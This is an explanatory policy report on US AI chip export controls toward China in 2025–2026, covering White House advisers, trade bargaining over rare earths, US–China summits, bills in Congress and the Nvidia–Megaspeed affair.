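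It is hard to know who is winning by this standard. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens, or pieces of text, that each country's models process, but nobody has a good way to do that for Chinese systems. A more basic problem is that customers don't have to take the whole stack. Andrew Lohn told a congressional advisory commission in April 2026 that American companies had lost the lead in open-weight models to Chinese ones. He argued that these cheap models undercut American AI services and reduce the leverage the United States would otherwise have as the world's supplier (Lohn 2026, *Andrew Lohn Testimony*). He said even large American companies use them, because they can run the models on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

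A company that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips therefore counts as a gain for American chips and a loss for American models. Krishnan did not want the world to use "Chinese models or Chinese chips". Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Those aims conflict if the American chips help Chinese developers make models that win customers abroad.

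Kratsios's comparison with Huawei works better for chips than for models, because a business can often change models in an afternoon. A country that has installed a mobile network or a data centre is reluctant to replace it, and programmers who have written software for Nvidia's chips have to rework some of it to run on another company's chips.

### Does refusing to sell help Huawei?

Krishnan answered opponents of the H20 sales by arguing that every American chip sold in China took revenue from Huawei and slowed its technical progress. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, made a milder version of this argument. She agreed that Washington should control the most advanced chips, but saw an opportunity to spread "an AI stack that is based on American technology", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

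Beijing soon complicated this argument by telling China's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. That decision supports part of Krishnan's reasoning, since Chinese officials evidently thought Nvidia would take business from Huawei if allowed to compete. But it also means that Washington can't open the market by itself, because Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei whatever American law allows.

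Krishnan's argument also depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Kratsios called the first-term restrictions on chipmaking machines probably among the strongest actions that administration took, "and most effective". To the extent that he is right, Huawei's sales are limited more by its production capacity than by competition. If it can already sell every chip it makes, imports from Nvidia would add to China's computing power while taking few sales from Huawei. The imports could still lower Huawei's prices and might keep Chinese programmers used to Nvidia's software, but those effects are smaller than the one Krishnan described.

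The payments Trump demanded from Nvidia and AMD also seem to conflict with this reasoning. As Axios pointed out, if revenue helps Huawei build faster, it should help American companies too, and the government was taking some of theirs.

### Would China stay dependent?

The usual objection is that China will depend on American chips only until it can replace them. In the meantime, Nvidia's chips would let Chinese laboratories train better models while Huawei improved its own.

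Computing power is also what Chinese laboratories lack most. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that American export controls and a shortage of capital were both holding them back. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan's figures give some support to both sides. Chips are valuable to Chinese companies because they have too few, but a shortage of money would limit how many they could buy even if Washington allowed the sales.

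Krishnan replied that China would get neither the best chips nor enough of them. "We're not giving them these GPUs in enough quantity," he said in September 2025, pointing out that Elon Musk alone planned to run a million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by early 2026. On the government's measure of processing performance, the H20 scores about 7 percent as high as the B200, a Blackwell chip, so this was a reasonable defence of selling it. The argument is weaker for the H200, which scores about 44 percent as high and which Trump agreed to sell three months later.

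The reply is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because sales must be large to take much revenue from Huawei or keep Chinese developers dependent, but small enough to leave Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Some volume of sales may meet both conditions, but neither Sacks nor Krishnan publicly explained how to find it. BIS later limited the volume to a share of American sales, which has no obvious connection to how much Huawei can produce.

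### Dario Amodei's case against chip sales

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the same event as Krishnan in September 2025 and drew the opposite conclusion. He said chips might be the only advantage the United States still had over China. "It is mortgaging our future as a country to sell these chips to China," he said. He also argued that the sales would undermine even the goal of gaining market share, because better computing power would help Chinese developers make more competitive models. This argument is harder for the advisers to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any assumption about AGI.

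Amodei's wider case depends on powerful AI arriving soon. According to Transformer, he has warned that China could surpass the United States "economically and militarily" if it builds such AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to keep up. The group would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms. Countries that refused would face the group's superior military.

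Amodei and the advisers disagree about strategy, but also about how quickly AI will improve and how soon China can make good chips in quantity. If AI keeps improving quickly and China needs many years, withholding chips gives the United States a large advantage at an important time. If progress slows, or Huawei catches up soon, the United States loses sales for little benefit. AI's progress in 2026 favours Amodei on the first question. The second is harder to settle, partly because Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate what they can make.

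Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers and does not offer its own models in China, so it loses little when Washington blocks chip sales. But companies aren't alone in arguing for controls. David Feith, a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, told senators in June 2026 that controls were important to preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

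### The conflict-of-interest charges against Sacks

Critics objected to Sacks's financial interests as well as his policies. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy to benefit industry while holding extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, but there is little doubt about the basic facts. Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among the companies he has invested in.

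*Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (Curi, 2026) explains that the law bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters where they have a financial interest. The government can waive the ban, and did so for Sacks. He also took steps in 2025 to sell his holdings in some companies, and he has denied having a conflict of interest. A waiver makes an official's work lawful, but it doesn't show whether his investments influenced his advice.

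The charge seems stronger on domestic regulation than on chips. Nearly any AI company gains from lighter rules, and Sacks argued for them consistently. The companies that gain directly from chip sales to China are Nvidia and AMD, neither of which is among the four companies Transformer names. Amazon, Meta and xAI buy enormous numbers of chips and might prefer not to compete with Chinese customers for them. Sacks may have believed what many technology investors believe. That would explain his advice without corruption, but the White House would still have been hearing mostly from one industry. Krishnan and Kratsios came from the same circle of companies and investors.

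### From Sacks to the Super Intelligence Force

When Sacks left the White House staff in March 2026, he became co-chair of the president's council of outside science and technology advisers. He kept talking to Trump and arguing for light regulation, according to Curi. Krishnan carried on his work inside the White House for three months. On June 6 he said he would leave too but gave no reason, the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported. He planned to start an outside institution to work on AI policy.

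By then, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had taken over much of their coordinating work. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, starting around the time Sacks left. She managed the many departments involved in AI policy.

On September 19 Trump announced that he would appoint a new AI czar and create an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force of his first term. He invited people of "High I.Q." to apply. The announcement surprised his advisers, and Curi's sources expected the new czar to lead a rebranding of AI. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, also saw the announcement as an attempt to counter the industry's bad publicity. Krishnan was again mentioned as a candidate, as was Sacks's podcast partner Chamath Palihapitiya, but Curi noted that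 investments in private companies were an obstacle for many candidates from the industry.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was another candidate for AI czar. He had long played a central part in AI policy, according to Gold and Talcott's *Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’* (2026). Trump ruled him out on September 25, saying he wanted Bessent to stay at the Treasury, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

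In early October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force. Unlike Sacks, Clayton has spent his career in law and financial regulation, including as a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. His stated aims were to make sure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put Americans' interests first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the statement is not evidence that Clayton expects AGI soon. Clayton has 120 days, until about the end of January 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

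Stan notes that the Force has no budget. Clayton leads it alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's research chief. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On November 6, Trump announced that he was moving Wiles to another role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). That removed one of the two people the Force reported to, and the White House began looking for ways to fill what The Information calls a "void". Clayton now formally leads the Force, Kratsios still runs the science office, and Bessent has the most influence on matters involving China.

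### How much of the policy was theirs?

The advisers had the most influence on exports to friendly countries. Trump adopted Kratsios's plan to export complete packages, dropped Biden's country limits and approved the large Gulf sales that Krishnan cited as an example of the strategy.

The advisers had less control over chip sales to China. Sacks and Krishnan were both in office when the administration stopped H20 sales, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly did much to change Trump's mind afterwards. Huang and the advisers were making nearly the same argument, so their influence is difficult to separate. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* accuses Sacks of repeating Nvidia's talking points "almost verbatim". That description is hostile, but the two positions did overlap a great deal. The advisers left open questions such as what the government should get in return for allowing the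 sales, and Trump decided to ask for a share of the money.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models, six days after Krishnan announced his resignation and while he was still in his job. The decision was very unlikely to persuade other countries to rely on American AI. The November rule on remote access, from the Treasury and the National Security Council, was also poorly suited to winning market share, because it made it harder for data centres in Malaysia and Brazil to buy Nvidia's chips.

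## How have trade bargaining and AI talks with Beijing affected policy?

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both negotiated with China while saying the United States was racing against it. Biden's officials talked to China about the dangers of AI but refused to discuss loosening the export controls on chips. Trump brought those controls into his trade negotiations in 2025, after China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories could hardly get anywhere else.

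### Biden's talks on AI risk

In November 2023, a month after BIS banned the A800 and H800, Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Xi also complained about the export controls, and Biden said they would continue where national security required.

The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that their policies for protecting technology were not up for negotiation. Tarun Chhabra, who had done much to design the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement.

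In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify compliance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the statement a milestone and attributes the lack of a second round of AI talks to Trump's return to office. But no second round took place in Biden's last eight months either.

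About two weeks after the Lima meeting, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. Beijing responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Keeping the chip controls out of the talks protected the controls but left Biden with little to offer that Beijing wanted.

### How rare earths gave Beijing leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals used in the powerful magnets inside car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. Several countries mine them, but China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets. In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets containing them. Carmakers can't build cars without the magnets, so a shortage can stop production in a way that a tariff, which importers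 can pay, does not. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

Chip rules entered the negotiations almost at once. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days. A day after they announced the deal, BIS issued its guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips, and Beijing complained that this undermined the agreement. Washington accused Beijing of holding up magnet licences and restricted exports of chip-design software until Beijing relented in July.

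When Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20 later that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of the magnet deal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had bargained with the H20 controls in its talks with China. Sriram Krishnan was arguing that summer that selling the H20 helped the United States win the AI race, which is hard to reconcile with treating the sales as a concession.

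### What the autumn 2025 truce suspended

At the end of September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. On October 9, Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls, modelled in part on the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Beijing would decide case by case on licence applications for rare earths used to make advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. In principle, this gave Chinese officials a say over some of the same foreign factories that BIS had been regulating since 2020.

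Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi then agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

| | Washington | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Suspended the rule on affiliates for a year | Suspended the October rare-earth controls for a year, and the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| Tariffs | Halved a 20 percent tariff linked to fentanyl and kept larger increases on hold | Suspended retaliatory tariffs |
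| Shipping | Suspended port fees on Chinese ships | Suspended port fees on American ships |
| Other promises | | Buy soybeans, restrict fentanyl ingredients and end retaliation against American chipmakers |

The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed rare-earth controls. But Beijing had kept its April licensing system, so it could slow deliveries again at any time. After the two presidents met in May 2026, the White House reported only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of several metals, according to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026).

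The rule on affiliates was a more serious concession than the software restriction, because the rule closed a loophole that officials had worried about for years. Washington had imposed the software restriction during the dispute, largely to have something to trade.

Trump did hold back Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On his way to Busan he said he might discuss them with Xi, and afterwards he said they had not come up. The Wall Street Journal reported that several advisers, including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had talked him out of raising them. Trump also left Blackwell out of the H200 deal five weeks later.

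### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips

Chip sales can win goodwill or market share only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting and that it helped turn them against Nvidia's H20 chip.

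Chinese officials had other reasons for suspicion. The AI Action Plan had just recommended location features for exported chips, and within days Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. The investigation led to what *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026) calls a de facto import ban. China's internet regulator also told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

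Beijing was just as wary of the H200. By the time Trump visited in May 2026, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University objects that his explanation ignores the American conditions. Chinese officials feared that someone might tamper with the chips during testing in the United States, and thought that accepting the payment to Washington would mean accepting its authority over China's supply chain.

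Beijing could be choosy because it had alternatives. Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's chips, six days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such a move "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

Beijing seems to have been rationing American chips since it began letting some H200s in that August, admitting some when its companies are short and reserving other customers for Huawei. It also objected strongly when Washington restricted the rental of chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese companies still badly want the computing power. An H200 licence is therefore a weak bargaining tool for Washington, because Beijing can use as much of it as it likes without offering anything in return.

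### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to create a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive. A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

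Bessent, who was to represent the United States in the dialogue, told CNBC that the talks would develop "best practices" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", by which he mainly meant criminals and terrorists. This was an easier subject than the one in Geneva because it left out the two governments' own use of AI. He also said the United States was able to have the conversation "because we are in the lead".

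It was unclear how much the chip controls figured in the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they were not a major topic. Trump first told reporters that chips hadn't come up, then said they had, adding that "something could happen on that". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced few major new deals.

The two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump shortly before Xi came to Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The presidents held their main talks on September 24. Two days later, their governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026, citing both sides' statements).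 One government could use the channel to ask the other whether a damaging cyberattack by an AI system was deliberate.

The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the Chinese account, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

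In trade talks, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, extended the Busan truce by only two months, from November 10, 2026, to January 10, 2027. Bessent said they had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026), but he didn't promise one by the new deadline. The two sides also agreed to discuss cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country.

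The talks left the hardest questions for later. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists these as tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions. Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, almost a year after the White House had announced the effective end of China's rare-earth export controls.

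### Bessent, Lutnick and the November rule

Both governments put the extension into effect in early November. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Beijing extended its pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls. BIS kept its affiliates rule suspended until the same day in January.

Meanwhile, Trump's officials were arguing over how far to go to protect the truce. Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since both sought the job of treasury secretary, and they had already clashed over trade policy. Although Bessent ran the negotiations with China, he pressed for action against companies suspected of diverting chips, and Lutnick resisted.

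Caputo and Curi's unnamed sources describe an Oval Office meeting on November 5, 2026, at which Lutnick warned that such action "will start a trade war with China". Rubio, Greer and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sided with Bessent, as did Elon Musk, whom Trump phoned for advice. The others replied that China was already doing what Lutnick feared. Trump told them to go ahead, but after they left the room Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back".

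Trump confirmed the disagreement, saying the two men "have two different views" and that one of them "wants to have a blow-up with China", according to CNN's reporting in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). He also defended Lutnick's delay in acting against Megaspeed, because acting earlier could have damaged relations with Beijing.

By then the Treasury and the National Security Council had got their way on the remote access rule, which the administration announced three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions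 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The meeting went ahead anyway, and it was friendly. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they agreed to keep the truce. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

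They made less progress on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he told other Pacific leaders that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Trump's remarks to NBC mentioned the dialogue session the White House had promised by November, or reported that the incident channel was working. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

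### Does Trump care more about trade than about the race?

Trump's defence of Lutnick is the best evidence that he delays chip controls to protect relations with Beijing. Officials had told him that a company was probably passing advanced chips to China, and he thought avoiding a quarrel was a good enough reason to wait. The delay fits a wider pattern. Caputo and Curi found in early November that the Commerce Department had not added a single company to the Entity List in more than a year, a period that includes the whole truce. Biden, by contrast, restricted memory chips two weeks after a friendly meeting with Xi and accepted China's retaliation.

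The comparison is a little unfair to Trump, because Beijing never used rare earths against Biden on the same scale. American weapons makers and chip toolmakers need these metals too, so a president who cared only about the AI race might still have allowed H20 sales to get them. But Trump's tariffs had provoked China's April controls on rare earths. He had put the tariffs first, and relaxing chip controls was one of the concessions he made to limit the damage.

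There is also good evidence that a president can get talks with Beijing while continuing to compete with it. Biden banned the A800 a month before he proposed AI talks to Xi, and Xi accepted. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) recounts that in the weeks around Trump's Beijing visit, his administration sanctioned Chinese companies and the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying of American AI models. BIS listed Megaspeed four days after the Shenzhen meeting.

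The November rule is weaker evidence than it looks. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's controls, called it "the first good-faith effort" to close loopholes in a year and a half. But the administration issued it only after Huang's brief resignation from Nvidia over a relationship with a Megaspeed employee had put the Commerce Department under intense pressure. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before he meets Xi, so the administration may bargain with the rule itself.

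Trump has kept Blackwell chips out of the bargaining for more than a year, despite Nvidia's wish to sell more in China. He seems much more willing to trade away or delay the less visible work of listing companies and closing loopholes, although the controls on the best chips depend on it. The truce and the suspension of the rule on affiliates expire on January 10, 2027. If he loosens the remote access rule to get another extension, it will be hard to argue that he puts the AI race ahead of trade.

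## Why does Congress want stricter chip controls than the White House?

On December 8, 2026, Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released a defence bill that would bar Donald Trump for at least 18 months from letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Republicans still controlled both houses of Congress. Some of the restriction's strongest supporters were Republicans who otherwise back Trump, and they worked on it with Democrats who agree with them on little else.

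Congress and the White House are closer on chip policy than their speeches suggest. The administration already refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, and the bill would still let it license the H200. Members of Congress mainly object that Trump can change either policy whenever he likes, and that he has treated export controls as something to trade.

### What Banks, Mast, Meeks and Warren want

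Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wants to keep China's military and economy behind. He told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that the country that leads in AI will "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Two weeks later, he also called the race a moral one at an event with Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Mast compared the US to a superhero and China to a supervillain.

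Mast has also said that giving China "any capability, any inroad, any advantage" in AI would be "nonsensical", Roll Call reported. Taken literally, this rules out the strategy that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan recommended, of selling China good chips but not the best ones, because even the H20 gives China some capability.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, objects mainly to the administration bargaining over export controls. In January 2026 he accused it of using them "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China". He had good grounds, since Howard Lutnick and Scott Bessent had both publicly linked the H20 to trade talks. Meeks has his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

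Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is more concerned about Nvidia's influence. She wants Congress to set the policy by law so that technology executives can't shape it in private talks with the president. She said in September that Jensen Huang should not "decide our AI policy to benefit his own personal bottom line", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

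All four can vote for the same bill because a law limiting Trump's discretion over chip exports would keep chips from China, take them out of the tariff talks and give Nvidia less reason to lobby the White House.

### Conviction, committee power and party advantage

Republicans probably acted more out of conviction than Democrats did, because they had to oppose their own president. In January 2026 Sacks, then still AI czar, endorsed a social media post claiming that Republican opponents of Trump and former Obama and Biden staff were behind Mast's chip bill. Mast's committee approved it anyway, 42 to 2. Banks had lost a similar fight the year before and tried again. House Republicans had also demanded tougher controls under Joe Biden, so they did not adopt the position to embarrass Trump.

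Democrats can also use the issue to attack Trump from the right. On September 23, six weeks before the midterm elections and the day before Trump's main talks with Xi Jinping in Washington, Warren held a news conference with Chuck Schumer, now the Senate minority leader, and Andy Kim of New Jersey. "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," Schumer said.

Democrats wanted stricter chip controls, but their actions in July showed that opposing the war in Iran mattered more to them. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill that was supposed to carry the chip measures because they opposed the war, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212, and most Democrats voted against it for the same reason.

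Committee power is a weaker motive, though it helps to explain the lopsided votes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee export controls, and their members from both parties gain influence if the Commerce Department has to consult them. Mast modelled his bill on the way Congress reviews arms sales, which his committee also handles. The bill would have given the two committees 30 days to review a chip licence and try to block it. But members were just as keen on bills that gave the Commerce Department new duties without giving the committees a new role, so power can't have been their only motive.

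Members of Congress also don't have to negotiate with Beijing. If China stops exporting rare-earth magnets, carmakers will expect the president to get shipments resumed. A senator can vote for tougher controls without solving that problem, so Congress and the White House would probably disagree somewhat whichever party held the presidency.

### The five bills

| Bill | What it would require | How far it had got by December 9, 2026 |
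| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China | The Senate passed it inside its 2025 defence bill, 77 to 20; negotiators removed it that December |
| AI Overwatch Act | The Commerce Department refuses licences for the best chips and notifies Congress before approving weaker ones | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's version, 42 to 2, in January 2026; a version is in the new defence bill |
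| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips carry a way to check their location, and exporters report diversion or tampering | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version, 42 to 0, in March 2026; in the new defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Allies match American controls on chipmaking machines, or Washington applies its own controls to their companies | A softened version is in the new defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | The Commerce Department gets clear power to control the rental of chips abroad | The House passed it, 369 to 22, in January 2026; the new defence bill has a licence requirement for remote access |

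Banks and Warren wrote the GAIN AI Act in 2025, when American companies were complaining of chip shortages. It appealed to "America first" Republicans because it would have let American buyers go first without banning sales to China. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill therefore addressed a problem that didn't exist. The company led the lobbying to remove it, with the White House's support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Trump's rule on the H200, issued a few weeks after the bill's defeat, borrowed part of the idea by protecting American customers' orders.

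Banks introduced the Senate's AI Overwatch Act on April 30, 2026. His first cosponsors were three Democrats, including Warren, and two Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. The bill would require a separate licence for each sale of advanced chips to a "country of concern" and forbid blanket approvals, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

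The Chip Security Act, which Cotton leads in the Senate, calls for checks on chips' locations. One way to check is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. This gives only a rough distance, but that may be enough to tell Malaysia from northern China. The AI Action Plan had also recommended location checks, so on this point Congress was trying to make the administration follow its own recommendation.

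The MATCH Act covers the machines that China needs to make its own chips. Ricketts introduced it with Schumer, Kim and the Idaho Republican Jim Risch. Biden's officials had exempted Japan and the Netherlands from similar controls, but the MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to impose their own. If they missed it, Washington would control their companies' machines itself, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology.

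### How the Nvidia affair changed the odds

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They also allege that she has links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies and Jensen Huang disputes.

The allegations about Megaspeed matter more for export policy than the relationship does. In November 2023, three weeks after Biden's officials stopped Chinese-owned companies from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries, a company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore firm. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which draws on New York Times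 reporting. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed China's Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without licences because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Sellers don't need a licence to supply Aivres, because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

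Chris McGuire helped design Biden's controls, so he has a stake in the argument, but the dates and sums he cites are specific. If they are accurate, Nvidia had reasons to ask more questions in 2023, regardless of what its chief executive knew. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, but the company has denied wrongdoing.

Huang resigned in the second week of November. On November 12 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). White House officials were discussing whether to push out Lutnick, whom members of Congress blamed for the lack of additions to the Entity List. The administration's rule on renting chips abroad followed on November 16. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department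 moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited government information in saying that his return posed no national security risk, and Trump claimed credit for the reinstatement. This did not satisfy Congress, and House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on December 1. The Senate Banking Committee held a public hearing two days later.

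Huang told the senators that he probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. He said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, that he hadn't known Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he couldn't be held responsible for whom his customers sold to. In his prepared testimony, he admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics", and said that national security came first. Banks replied that this contradicted what Huang had told senators in private meetings.

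Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang did not give a number. McGuire considers this the most important question, because without an answer nobody can say how much the alleged smuggling helped China. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in criminal investigations into chip smuggling, but prosecutors are treating the company as a witness, not a target. A department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

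The scandal helped the bills, but Senate Republicans had agreed to put the chip measures in the defence bill months before it broke. The GAIN AI Act had also reached the Senate's bill in 2025, and Nvidia got it taken out during the final negotiations with the House. After the scandal, the company was in no position to do that again in December 2026. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged members to act, even though it was written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that usually favours free markets.

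The hearing probably mattered less than the weeks before it. Banks said the hearing had "made the case about why we have to pass that legislation now". But Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, had approved adding the bills before he opened it, according to The Business Times. His was the last approval party leaders needed, according to Bloomberg (cited in Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

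### What the defence bill would change

As of December 9, 2026, the three bills named in the defence package (AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH) were not law. The House could vote on the package within days. The Senate would then have to pass it and Trump sign it.

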